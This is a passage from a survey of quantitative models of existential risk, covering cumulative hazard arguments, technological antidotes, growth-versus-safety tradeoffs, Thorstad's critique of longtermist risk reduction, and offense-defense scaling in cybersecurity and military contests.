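Phil Goetz argued on the discussion site LessWrong that the hazards will keep adding up because, as long as technology keeps changing, somebody will repeatedly gain the ability to destroy all life before anyone has developed a defense. Rational decision-makers might not prevent this, since each could reasonably accept a tiny chance of disaster in return for a large benefit. A civilization that takes a million gambles, each with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, has a 63 percent chance of losing at least one.

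Critics replied that the number of apocalyptic technologies may be finite, and that life becomes harder to destroy as it spreads through space. Goetz had considered both possibilities and acknowledged that his case was not conclusive. He suggested that weapons might grow more powerful as civilization expands, perhaps until someone could make black holes explode, which his critics dismissed as a fantasy.

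Goetz's argument makes doom certain only for someone who is certain that the dangers never end, so the reply that their number is finite matters even if it is uncertain. If there is a 20 percent chance that the dangers run out, and a civilization would then have an even chance of surviving them, its chance of lasting indefinitely is at least 10 percent, even if endless dangers would certainly destroy it. The longer it survives, the more reason its members have to think that the dangers will run out.

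### A finite urn with antidotes

The critics' reply corresponds to a version of Bostrom's urn that holds a fixed number of balls. Suppose ten of them are black, and each has a 10 percent chance of destroying civilization when somebody draws it. The chance of surviving all ten is 35 percent, whether the urn holds a thousand white balls or a trillion. After that, the step risk of discovery is over. (If every black ball were certain to destroy its inventors, as in Bostrom's strictest description, one would be enough, and a finite urn would be no comfort.)

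State risk would remain even after every ball had been drawn from the urn. If each of the ten black balls adds a lasting hazard of 0.01 percent a year, the civilization will face a constant hazard of 0.1 percent a year, and the sum of that hazard over all future years will be infinite. For the civilization to be safe, some inventions must cancel the hazards that others create.

Maxwell Tabarrok, in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, calls inventions that protect against dangerous technologies "technological antidotes". In his version of the urn, drawing a white ball can change the color of a black one. Cheap vaccines, better protective equipment or genetically improved immune systems could each protect people from an engineered pathogen. Even "easy nukes" would do less damage if people lived far apart in explosion-resistant buildings. If every black ball has an antidote, a civilization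 that has drawn every ball is safe.

Tabarrok considers such a pairing almost certain because he estimates that there is at most about one black ball for every 500 million white ones. But most white balls have nothing to do with any particular danger. New kitchen gadgets, for example, wouldn't stop a pathogen. He also infers that the antidotes exist by assuming that technological maturity is stable, so his model can't be used to prove that it is.

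Even if every danger has an antidote, a civilization has to survive long enough to find it. Suppose a black ball destroys civilization at once unless its antidote has already been drawn. If the order is random, each antidote has an even chance of coming before its black ball, so with ten black balls the chance of surviving them all is 1 in 1,024. Tabarrok points out that drawing several balls together helps, because a black ball is harmless if its antidote is drawn with it, but the benefit is very small in a large urn. If people draw 100 balls at a time from an urn of a million, the chance that a given black ball is harmless rises only from 50 percent to about 50.005 percent.

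Speed helps more when a black ball leaves some time to respond, and this is Tabarrok's best argument for general technological progress. Suppose each black ball carries a 1 percent yearly chance of catastrophe until its antidote arrives 50 years later. The chance of surviving those 50 years is 61 percent. If all research went twice as fast, the antidote would arrive in 25 years and the chance of surviving until then would be 78 percent. Over ten such periods in a row, the faster pace would raise the chance of survival from less than 1 percent to about 8 percent.

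The argument's weakness is that it treats a defense as ready once someone discovers it, even though people must still put it in place everywhere. A defender of the model could reply that only something cheap and powerful enough to prevent the catastrophe in practice counts as an antidote, but then it is much less obvious that every danger has one.

### Choosing the order of discovery

Differential technological development is an attempt to change the order of the draws. If it raised each antidote's chance of coming first from 50 to 80 percent, the chance of getting through ten immediately fatal black balls would rise from 0.1 to 11 percent. If each antidote had a 95 percent chance of coming first, the chance of getting through all ten would be 60 percent.

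The policy requires some clue to the color of a ball before anyone draws it. Bostrom imagines that the balls' textures correlate with their colors. Some cases seem clear enough, and he advises against work on bioweapons and on using lasers to separate uranium isotopes. Tabarrok replies that the distant effects of research are much harder to foresee. If nuclear war killed billions of people, quantum mechanics would turn out to have been a black ball, but nobody could have known that when physicists developed it. Some technologies could also both protect and endanger people. Research on cheaper vaccine production, for example, might make pathogens easier to produce.

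Regulation meant to put beneficial technologies ahead of dangerous ones can even do the reverse. Laser enrichment could supply fuel for power stations or material for bombs. Tabarrok argues that if governments banned it, companies such as GE and Hitachi would obey, while North Korea or Iran might continue. The ban would then hold back the peaceful uses more than the military ones. This is a good reason to keep rules narrow and consider who will follow them, but it doesn't show that every attempt to steer research fails. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, who generally favor faster growth, accept that promoting vaccines while discouraging pathogen engineering may well reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research.

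### Jones's choice between growth and safety

People can also respond to danger by deciding how much risk to accept. In *Life and Growth* (2010), the economist Charles Jones compares economic growth to Russian roulette because nearly all new ideas make people richer, but a few might kill enormous numbers of them. He asks whether a society should at some point decide it is rich enough and stop pursuing growth.

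In his simplest model, each generation chooses a growth rate, *g*, when it is young. Faster growth makes people richer in old age but lowers their chance of reaching it, which is *e* to the power −*δg*, where *δ* measures how deadly growth is. Their choice depends on *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls by a factor of 2 to the power *γ*.

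If *γ* is below one, people keep wanting more growth. With *γ* at one half and *δ* at one tenth, they choose to become five times richer every generation. Jones allows the risk to fall either on individuals separately or on everyone together. In the second case, each generation in this example accepts a 33 percent chance of extinction, so the chance of surviving ten generations is about 2 percent.

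If *γ* is one or more, growth slows until it stops. As people get richer, they value additional consumption less and less compared with additional years of life. Jones gives the example of adding sushi for breakfast when you already eat it for lunch, dinner and a midnight snack. Because consumption levels off, total growth and total risk are both finite, and a civilization that survives this risk goes on forever. Technology stops advancing in this model because people no longer think the next discovery is worth the danger, even though many discoveries may remain.

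Jones then adds a second kind of research, which produces ideas that save lives. In this model growth never stops completely, but it can slow, for example from 4 percent a year to 1 percent, as people put more of their effort into safety. People with ordinary preferences choose a form of differential technological development.

People make these choices for their own benefit and may still accept very large risks. Jones (2025) considers a one-time gamble on AI that would greatly speed up growth but might kill everyone. People with a *γ* of 1 would accept a 33 percent risk, while people with a *γ* of 2 or 3 would accept 2 percent or less. But if AI also halved death rates, even people with a *γ* of 3 would accept about 25 percent, because they are already likely to die of something else. A civilization that took four gambles of that size would have a 32 percent chance of surviving all four.

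### The rise and fall of risk

In 2019 Leopold Aschenbrenner used similar reasoning to explain why there might be a time of perils. People may now be advanced enough to destroy themselves but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. Faster growth would increase the danger at first and reduce it later. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that catastrophe might be unavoidable if risk grows strongly with the size of the economy and safety research quickly becomes less productive. A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* thought the result depended mainly on the assumption that safety research reduces risk exponentially and at a fast rate.

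Trammell and Aschenbrenner later built a simpler model, in which

hazard rate = constant × *A*^*α* × *x*^*β*

Here *A* is the level of technology, measured by the most that people could consume, and *x* is the share of that maximum they actually consume. They give up the rest for safety, either by paying for protection or by banning profitable but dangerous activities. Technology makes the world more dangerous if people don't respond, so *α* is above zero.

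The model also assumes that *β* is larger than *α*, so the hazard would fall if people kept their consumption fixed and put all the gains from new technology into safety. If *β* were not larger, they could avoid catastrophe only by reducing consumption toward zero. The assumption plays the same role as the fourth step of the saturation argument, that every route to mass destruction has an affordable defense. Trammell and Aschenbrenner adopt it because survival would otherwise be hopeless in the model, and they do not measure it.

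At first people are poor and make no sacrifices for safety, so the hazard rises with technology. Once they are rich enough, they begin to give up consumption, and the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve that economists draw for pollution. The speed of the fall depends on *γ*:

- If *γ* is above one, the hazard eventually falls exponentially, and survival is possible.
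- If *γ* is exactly one, the hazard falls in inverse proportion to time, as in the last column of the table above, and catastrophe is certain in the end.
- If *γ* is below one, the hazard settles at a constant level, and catastrophe is again certain.

Standard estimates in macroeconomics put *γ* above one. In a simulation with *γ* at 1.5 and technology growing 2 percent a year, the hazard is about 0.1 percent a year today and begins to fall after about 25 years. The chance of surviving forever is about 65 percent, but this requires people to give up a growing share of their potential consumption for safety. In the long run, the share they keep for themselves shrinks by 1.2 percent a year. After less than four centuries of decline at that rate, they would be spending 99 percent of their potential consumption on safety. They would still become richer, because technology grows faster than the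 share shrinks.

### When faster growth lowers total risk

If the hazard depends only on the level of technology, the risk at each level is the hazard multiplied by the time spent there. Moving faster through the same levels reduces the total risk, even if the hazard rises more steeply for a while. In the simulation, jumping ten years ahead raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. Permanent stagnation makes catastrophe certain, because the hazard then stays constant and above zero forever.

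This result counts against the hope that technological maturity will bring safety. The model assumes that technology grows without limit. If a civilization's technology reached a ceiling, its hazard would stop falling, just as it would under stagnation, and catastrophe would eventually come. Even endless growth may not be enough if it is slow. With the simulation's parameters, survival is possible only if technology grows faster than the fifth power of time. Estimates by Bloom and colleagues imply that with a constant number of researchers, technology would grow roughly as time to the power 0.3.

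In the model, people could be very rich, care a great deal about safety and follow the best available policy, and still be certain to suffer a catastrophe once their technology stopped improving. This result assumes that people can never buy complete protection while they still consume anything. A mature civilization could avoid this outcome if its defenses reduced some dangers to exactly zero, or if it kept improving its institutions after its technology stopped improving.

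Faster growth can also lower the chance of survival if safety measures improve at a rate that doesn't depend on technology. In an example from the same paper, the hazard at time *t* is *A* divided by (1 + *t*)², where *A* is the level of technology. If *A* grows as the square root of 1 + *t*, the cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14 percent. If *A* grows as (1 + *t*) to the power 1.5, the cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. Treaties and institutions might well improve independently of technology in this way, since faster research doesn't necessarily make countries negotiate faster.

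The effect of speed is different again when the danger comes from developing technologies. If working twice as fast doubles the hazard rate but halves its duration, the total risk stays the same. If it more than doubles the hazard rate, for instance because people have less time to notice mistakes, faster progress is more dangerous. Good policy can reduce this extra danger when one safety measure covers many experiments at once, as monitoring wastewater for new diseases can. Safety equipment doesn't have this advantage, because each laboratory has to buy its own.

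Carl Shulman raised a more basic objection in the discussion of the 2019 paper, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. Countries build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, and they may keep doing so however rich they become. A single planner for the whole world could trade consumption for safety, but rival governments cannot do so unless they find a way to trust each other. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that their result can fail if policy is bad enough for long enough. Present spending looks far from the best policy. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) found that in most of the cases he considered, spending at least 1 percent of national output a year on AI risk alone would be justified, even if people cared nothing about future generations. Ord estimated that the whole world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing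 existential risk in 2020, though Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this leaves out a great deal of relevant spending.

### Thorstad's challenge

David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that reducing risk is usually less valuable when the risk is high, because a civilization that faces the same risk in every later century probably has a short future. People who think the present is extremely dangerous often conclude instead that reducing the danger must be extraordinarily valuable.

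His simplest model gives each century the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which is four centuries' worth at a risk of 20 percent per century and almost a thousand at 0.1 percent. If people cut the risk by a fraction *f*, but only in the present century, the benefit is *fv* whatever the starting risk, so even eliminating this century's risk would add only one century's worth of value. A higher starting risk means the cut prevents more danger, but it also shortens the future being saved, and the two effects cancel.

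Thorstad tests several assumptions that might make reducing risk more valuable. If a century's value grows in proportion to its number, counting from the present one, cutting this century's 20 percent risk by a tenth is worth half of the present century. If value grows with the square of that number, the same cut is worth four and a half times the present century. If all centuries are equally valuable, even cutting the risk by nine tenths in every century from now on would be worth only 45 centuries. He concludes that the most promising assumption is the time of perils hypothesis, that risk is high now but will soon drop to a very low level.

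Reducing risk now has very large value only if risk later falls both soon and steeply. Suppose the risk is 20 percent in each of the next three centuries and 0.01 percent in every century after that. Lowering this century's risk from 20 to 18 percent then adds about 128 centuries of expected survival. It adds only about three if the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, and little more than one if the period lasts three centuries but the later risk is 1 percent. Thorstad considers the hypothesis that risk will fall this way poorly supported. His calculations show why it needs evidence of its own, since the fact that present efforts would be more valuable if safety were coming doesn't make safety more likely.

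The growth models provide part of the missing support by giving a reason why risk might rise and then fall. There is independent evidence that *γ* is above one, but much less for the assumption that safety always remains affordable. In the simulation, the hazard eventually halves only about every 170 years, a far more gradual decline than the sudden drop in Thorstad's model.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, challenges the size of the constant risk instead. The economist Nicholas Stern used a figure of 0.1 percent a year, but Yew-Kwang Ng has suggested that this is at least ten times too high. If 0.1 and 0.01 percent are equally likely to be correct, the chance of surviving ten thousand years is 18 percent, nearly all of it from the possibility that the lower figure is right. The reply adds that most catastrophes would not kill everyone. A nuclear war might destroy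 civilization but leave survivors who lasted until an asteroid or supervolcano killed them. These points make the expected future considerably longer, but under a constant hazard extinction is still certain eventually.

Matthew Rendall argues in *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024) that humanity will need some large change in its situation, because dealing with one risk after another won't be enough. Settling space could in principle be such a change. Suppose each settlement has a 10 percent chance of destruction every century, independently of the others, and that people replace the ones they lose and add one more each century. Civilization would end only if every settlement were destroyed in the same century. The chance of this is 10 percent with one settlement, 1 percent with two and 0.1 percent with three. Because these risks shrink fast enough to have a finite sum, civilization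 has an 89 percent chance of lasting forever, even though each settlement remains as vulnerable as before. The calculation fails if any one danger can reach every settlement. A constant risk of just 0.1 percent per century that all settlements would be destroyed together would reduce the chance of lasting forever to zero.

### Newer models of speed, pauses and competition

In a December 2025 revision of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask how fast technology should grow if the only aim is to minimize risk. They find that the best rate is typically positive and may easily be high. An example shows why a best rate can exist. Suppose that passing through a dangerous stage of technology at the present speed adds 0.20 to cumulative risk from the time spent there and 0.05 from hurried experiments. If doubling the speed halves the first amount and doubles the second, the total falls from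 0.25 to 0.20. Doubling the speed again brings the total back to 0.25.

2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter's commentary on the revision, concludes that freezing progress "mathematically guarantees eventual catastrophe". That is true only of a permanent freeze in a dangerous state. A ten-year pause at a hazard of 0.1 percent a year adds about one percentage point to cumulative risk. The pause could easily be worth that risk if people used it to develop protection against a larger danger.

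Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, research on more capable systems, and safety research. Operating a dangerous system creates state risk, and building a stronger one creates step risk. Slowing down adds months of state risk and does not by itself reduce the step risk, so delay helps only if safety research makes enough progress in the meantime.

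In Gan's main scenario, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as a proposed monthly limit allows, so safety researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. Even if they used all the company's computing power, this would take at least 17 of the 30 months available. One strategy is for the company to work only on safety at first, then follow the development path it would have taken at full speed. Because its computing power keeps growing, the delayed development needs a smaller share of it, leaving more for safety. This strategy would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 8 percent, even if safety research is less productive than the scenario assumes. The 75 percent is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan emphasizes that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

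Competition makes the effect of wealth on safety harder to predict. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. In the model, giving each company more resources always brings AGI's expected arrival forward, but it can either raise or lower the risk of disaster, and the direction of the effect changes at a certain cutoff.

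Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider a world run by AI that does nothing to reduce existential risk. In one version, the hazard is proportional to the logarithm of consumption, so it rises by a constant amount each year as the economy grows exponentially. In another, it rises toward an upper limit. The limit greatly affects how long people can expect to survive, but the probability of surviving forever is zero in both versions. For that probability to be above zero, the hazard would have to fall fast enough that its sum over all time is finite.

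## Models of attack and defense when both sides have ever more resources

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model and the fourth step of the saturation argument both assume that defense stays affordable even as attackers grow richer. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) found that in some conflicts, increasing both sides' resources together helps attackers at first and defenders later. This finding is some of the best support for the fourth step.

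### Contest success functions

The offense-defense balance is how much an attacker must spend, relative to a defender, to reach a given chance of success. If an attacker needs $3 million of forces to overcome $1 million of defenses, the balance is 3 to 1. Analysts have often treated this ratio as fixed, but Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that it may change as both sides spend more, so $6 million of forces might not overcome $2 million of defenses.

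If a country can afford a wall along only half of its border, invaders can go around it. If both sides double their spending, the wall covers the whole border, and the invaders may be worse off than before. France's Maginot Line did not extend along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap in 1940.

To allow for such effects, Garfinkel and Dafoe use a contest success function, a formula that economists also use to study competition. The function *F*(*A*, *D*) gives the result an attacker can expect when the attacker invests *A* and the defender invests *D*. The result might be the territory captured, the number of missiles that hit a ship, or the chance of winning. Raising *A* and *D* together shows which side benefits from growth.

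### Two sides searching for the same flaws

Their clearest example is the search for zero-days, which are software flaws known to an attacker but not to those who could repair them. Suppose a program has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*, each at random and independently of the other. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only those the defender missed. Each of the attacker's discoveries has a chance of (*N* − *D*)/*N* of being one of these, so if neither side's effort exceeds *N*, the attacker can expect to have

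*A*(*N* − *D*)/*N*

zero-days. With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the number rises and then falls:

| Flaws each side finds, out of 10 | Chance that the defender missed a given flaw | Expected zero-days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 |

When attacker and defender each find only a few flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so extra effort by both sides mostly gives the attacker more flaws to exploit. Once the defender has found most of the flaws, it has already fixed nearly everything the attacker finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

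The effort required of the attacker changes in the same way. To expect one zero-day, an attacker must put in 2 units of effort against a defender who puts in 5, but 10 units against a defender who puts in 9. The defender's effort has nearly doubled, while the effort the attacker needs has increased fivefold.

The model also bears on an old dispute about whether defenders should look for flaws at all. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that looking does little good, because attackers are unlikely to have found the same flaws. If each side finds 10 flaws out of 1,000, he is right, since on average 99 percent of the attacker's discoveries remain usable. His argument fails once defenders can find a large share of the flaws.

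In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) explain the idea to a wider audience and conclude that defenders will eventually discover every flaw that anyone can discover. They limit the idea to increases in existing kinds of force. New kinds of force are much harder to predict. Before the First World War, for example, most analysts failed to see how strongly machine guns and barbed wire favored the defense. This limit matters a great deal today but would matter less at technological maturity, when few new kinds of force would be left to invent.

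### Four conditions for the defense to win

Garfinkel and Dafoe generalize the model to any conflict in which an attacker can choose among several routes and each side decides how strongly to cover each one. Offensive-then-defensive scaling follows if four conditions hold, although it can also occur without them:

- Local defense superiority: an attack achieves almost nothing along a route that the defender has covered as fully as possible.
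- Defensive saturation: above some level of investment, the defender covers every route this fully.
- Gap exploitation: at some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to be much stronger than the defender on at least one route and to gain something there.
- Aggregative success: the whole attack achieves almost nothing if it fails on every route, and something significant if it succeeds on any.

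Gaps explain why attackers benefit first. The other conditions ensure that they eventually lose this benefit.

A ground invasion can meet all four, because a border has a limited length and an army can pack only so many soldiers into one place. Suppose a border has ten crossings, each with room for one unit of troops per side. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly. The attacker concentrates on a few crossings but loses two soldiers for each defender it faces. If both armies have 2 units, the attacker fills two crossings, meets 0.2 units of defenders at each, and gets 1.2 units through. If both have 4 units, it gets only 0.8 through. At 5 units each, nobody gets through, because half a unit of defenders can stop a full unit of attackers, so the defender can hold every crossing without filling it.

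### Missiles and drone swarms

Missile defense probably fails the saturation condition. Suppose an attacker fires *A* missiles at a ship, and the defender divides *D* interceptors evenly among them. Each interceptor has a chance *P* of destroying its target, and each missile that survives has a chance *Q* of hitting the ship. The expected number of hits is

*QA*(1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*)

If a defender fires one interceptor at each missile, interceptors work 90 percent of the time, and every missile that gets through hits its target, an attack with 10 missiles produces 1 hit on average and an attack with 1,000 produces 100. Equal growth in both arsenals therefore keeps helping the attacker, however large they become.

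The defender can compensate by firing several interceptors at each missile. To hold the expected number of hits to one, it needs one interceptor per missile against 10 missiles, two against 100 and three against 1,000. The total rises from 10 to 3,000, so the defender must outspend the attacker by a growing margin unless interceptors are cheaper than missiles. A very rich defender might afford this because the margin grows slowly, but only if the interceptors fail independently, which they may not, since a decoy that fools one may fool all three.

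To saturate the routes, the defender would need something like a wall of interceptors around the ship, blocking every possible path. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible even with an unlimited supply, because the interceptors would interfere with or destroy one another. A ship also has limited room to store and launch them.

An attack by thousands of drones resembles a missile attack, but defending drones can hover in one area, coordinate their movements, and destroy several attackers one after another. They could therefore more plausibly fill the airspace around a target. For this reason, Garfinkel and Dafoe consider an eventual defensive advantage plausible but far from certain. The relative sizes of the two swarms would also matter less if the main defense turned out to be guns or weapons that cover a wide area.

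These examples count against any general claim that wealth provides defenses. At the same level of wealth, a civilization could be safe from one weapon and exposed to another, depending on whether defenders can physically cover every route of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogen attacks to future work, so their models do not cover one of the most worrying cases.

### Flaws that keep arriving

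The zero in the last row of the table depends on the program having ten flaws and never gaining more. Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that no new flaws appear during the contest, and say that defenders would have a decisive advantage if they could find most of their flaws faster than new ones arrive. But Murphy and Stone (2025) note in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that, in practice, organizations keep adding functions, suppliers keep changing their code, and even repairs can introduce new flaws.

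Suppose that each month defenders remove a share *s* of the existing flaws and *v* new ones arrive. The number of flaws stops changing when arrivals equal removals, at *v*/*s*. With 100 arrivals a month and a removal rate of 20 percent, it settles at 500. A stock of 10,000 flaws would fall to about 1,500 after ten months and 600 after twenty, but never below 500. If defenders removed half of the existing flaws each month, the stock would settle at 200, and if they removed all of them, the 100 newest would still remain.

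Doubling both *v* and *s* leaves the stock unchanged, so a civilization that used better tools to write and repair software twice as fast would have as many open flaws as before. Growth in the number of systems can leave defenders worse off. In the original model, if each side finds 8 flaws out of 10, the attacker expects 1.6 zero-days. If the amount of software and both sides' efforts all grow tenfold, each side finds 80 out of 100 and the attacker expects 16. Defenders gain from greater resources only when those resources grow faster than what they must protect.

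Removing flaws before release reduces *v* itself. If developers caught 99 of every 100 flaws before anyone used the software, one would arrive each month, and at the same removal rate the stock would settle at 5. The stock would reach zero only if developers caught every flaw.

Defenders gain a further advantage, which the model leaves out, by searching a program before attackers have a copy. Murphy and Stone think that companies such as Google may soon have teams of AI agents examine all the software they rely on before deploying it. Attackers who then use similar tools will mostly be led to flaws that the developers have already removed. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and each side finds 100. If the searches are independent, the attacker can expect 90 zero-days. If the two sides find 95 of the same flaws, the attacker has only 5, even though 895 flaws remain undiscovered.

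A defender therefore needs to find only the flaws that an attacker can find. Today this protection may last only until someone invents a better search tool. At technological maturity there would be no much better tool left to invent, which supports the saturation argument. But an attacker could still run the same tool for longer than the defender did, or use it on a system whose owner had never run it.

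Defenders also have limited time and staff. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) treats flaws as jobs in a queue, which leave when defenders repair them or attackers exploit them. The *v*/*s* calculation assumes that defenders do more repairs whenever the stock of flaws grows. Defenders with a fixed capacity can't do this, and if flaws arrive faster than they leave, the queue grows without limit. The paper also finds that when AI speeds up arrivals, attacks and repairs by the same factor, successful attacks can increase by more than that factor.

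Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, add a growing crowd of attackers. In one version of their model, each attacker working on a flaw attracts others, so the crowd can grow exponentially until defenders repair the flaw. The average number of exploits per flaw is finite only if the crowd's growth rate is lower than both the rate at which defenders discover flaws and their spare repair capacity. Spare repair capacity is the rate at which defenders can make repairs minus the rate at which new flaws arrive.

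To see why, suppose defenders eliminate half of the remaining flaws each week, but the number of attackers on each surviving flaw triples. Each week then has one and a half times as many exploits as the week before, and the few flaws that last a very long time push the average number of exploits per flaw up without limit. In reality, the number of attackers can't grow forever, and in another version of the model, where attackers gradually lose interest, the average stays finite. But the slowest repairs can still lead to a lot of damage, even when typical repairs are fast.

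Cosandal and colleagues also give a numerical example in which defenders lose ground even though the AI capabilities of both sides improve by the same factor. Repairs keep up, but the number of attackers begins to grow faster than defenders can discover flaws, and the expected number of exploits becomes infinite. In this model, defenders with a fixed budget do best when their discovery rate equals their spare repair capacity, since money spent on the faster of the two does little to help the slower.

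### When a single success is enough

Two of the four conditions for offensive-then-defensive scaling require that an attack on a well-defended target achieve "approximately zero". That may be good enough for ordinary crime or war, but it may not be for an attack that could destroy civilization. If the expected number of successful attacks is 0.01 a year, the chance of at least one in a century is about 63 percent.

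A defender who finds nearly all of a system's flaws can still face a large danger if there are many of them. Suppose a system has 1,000 flaws and each side has a 99.9 percent chance of finding any given one. The attacker can still expect to have about one zero-day, a flaw the defender has missed. To reduce the expected number to 0.01, the defender would have to find 99.999 percent of the flaws.

However, a zero-day is not a catastrophe by itself. The Stuxnet attack on an Iranian nuclear facility used four of them. If an attacker must get through three independent layers of defense, each with a 1 percent chance of a usable gap, the chance of getting through all three is one in a million. But if the layers share a component, one flaw in it could open them all.

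In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in computer security and nine that defenders do. The first list includes the common claim that attackers need only one success, and the second includes the common claim that they must penetrate every defense. Both can be true. An attacker who wants to break into any one of a thousand companies needs a single weak target, while an attacker who wants to reach the controls of a particular reactor may have to pass many barriers in a row. Lohn finds the subject too varied for a single answer about whether AI will favor offense or defense.

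The fourth step of the saturation argument depends on which of these situations a danger resembles. If a pathogen can spread worldwide from any laboratory, attackers have a thousand separate chances. Defenders have several chances to stop each attempt to build a weapon that requires rare material, secret knowledge and a large factory.

### A defender's lead at a performance ceiling

In the models so far, both sides have the same technology. In reality, large companies and governments usually have better technology than small groups, and they can use this lead for defense. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* how the lead can persist even as technology spreads.

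Training an AI system to recognize images with 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. Falling costs have two effects. More people can afford any given capability, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. The biggest spenders can also afford a better capability than before, which is the performance effect. The biggest spenders therefore usually encounter each dangerous capability first. They might use it, for example, to find and repair software flaws before anyone else has a tool good enough to exploit them.

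The leaders' advantage over followers shrinks when performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that recognize handwritten digits have been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so even the richest company can't make a much better one. As costs keep falling, everyone else catches up. Once followers have equally good tools, the leaders can no longer protect people by staying ahead, and whether people can defend themselves depends mainly on whether the capability favors offense or defense.

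Pilz and colleagues write about particular uses of AI, but technological maturity would cap nearly every important capability at once. The leading defenders could no longer improve, while smaller groups could keep catching up. Maturity would thus remove one of the main sources of safety that existed before it.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reaches a similar result with a simple formula. Large organizations, which build the defenses, use the newest technology. Small ones, which pose the threat, lag behind by *T* years. If technology grows at a rate *g*, the ratio of defensive to offensive capabilities is

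(*s*/*o*)(1 + *g*)^*T*

where *s* and *o* here measure how readily science produces defensive and offensive capabilities. With a lag of 20 years, growth of 5 percent a year multiplies the defenders' ratio by about 2.7. Growth of 2 percent multiplies it by 1.5. When growth stops, the multiplier is 1 and only *s*/*o* remains.

AI could shrink the benefit even while growth continues, by giving small organizations early access to new capabilities. If they immediately obtained half of the capabilities that only large organizations have, 5 percent growth would multiply the ratio by only about 1.5. The formula also assumes that attackers are small, so it doesn't apply to a hostile government with the newest technology.

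A large defender would keep some advantages even once AI performance reached a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues point out that it could run more copies of an AI system, or faster ones. More copies would help greatly in a search for a limited number of flaws, but might help much less in biology, where even a very capable protein-prediction system might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker system.

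Some intrinsic balances overwhelmingly favor the defense. Lohn notes that even an extremely advanced AI could not guess a random password faster than its computing power allowed. Each random letter or digit added to a case-sensitive password multiplies the number of possibilities by 62, while the defender types only one more character. About four extra characters can therefore stop an attacker with a million times more computing power. The fourth step would be easy to defend if every danger resembled password guessing, but nothing in the models suggests that every danger does.

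### Attackers who adapt to the defense

A repaired flaw usually stays repaired, but many defenses work by recognizing attacks, and attackers can learn to avoid being recognized. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models an arms race in which the attacker's investment in AI both strengthens its attacks and weakens the defender's existing protection. The "discount" is the share of its effectiveness that this protection loses.

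The model uses a Tullock contest, a standard type of contest success function in which the chance of winning depends on the two sides' relative strength. The odds of a breach are

starting odds × *h*/(1 + *δds*)

Here *h* is the strength of the attack, *d* is the defender's investment, *s* is the quality of the defender's information about attacks, and *δ* is how effective the defender's investment remains. The attacker's investment raises *h* and lowers *δ*.

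Suppose the chance of a breach starts at 10 percent and the defender invests enough to divide the odds by ten. The chance falls to 1.1 percent. If the attacker then doubles the strength of its attacks, the chance rises to 2.2 percent. If the attacker also halves the effectiveness of the defender's investment, the chance rises to 3.9 percent. An attacker gains more from learning to get around defenses when the defender has invested more in them.

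In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a defender can eventually run out of flaws to find, but in Bono's, no amount of investment reduces the chance of a breach to zero. Under certain conditions, including a limit on how quickly attackers can wear down the defenses, both sides' spending settles at a steady level. The defender stops investing when further protection costs more than it is worth.

The remaining risk falls slowly as the stakes rise. Bono's formula implies that if the attacker's investment stays the same, a defender with 100 times as much to lose will accept a tenth as much risk, and one with 10,000 times as much to lose will accept a hundredth. A civilization defending its own survival would spend heavily, but in this model it would still face a constant risk in every period, which makes eventual catastrophe certain.

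Which model fits better depends on the kind of defense. Replacing a faulty lock permanently closes one way in, while training guards to recognize burglars gives burglars a reason to disguise themselves. Bono considers whether defenders could escape the problem by attacking their own systems to find weaknesses first. This would help, but defenders would still have to make repairs without interrupting service or breaking other systems, a constraint attackers don't face. Bono's model also relies on assumptions about how attackers and defenders compete, and includes no measurements of how quickly real attackers wear down defenses.

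Bono's most hopeful result is that a defender with many systems can keep its advantage if warnings from one system help protect the others. Suppose that when a company has one system to protect, an extra unit of attack changes the chance of a breach half as much as an extra unit of defense. If the company must divide its attention among ten systems, such as email, user accounts and servers, and learns nothing about one from attacks on another, extra attack becomes five times as effective as extra defense. If warnings from each system are fully useful for the others, the ratio stays at one half, however many systems there are. If the warnings are half as useful, the ratio for ten systems is about 0.9, which still slightly favors the defender.

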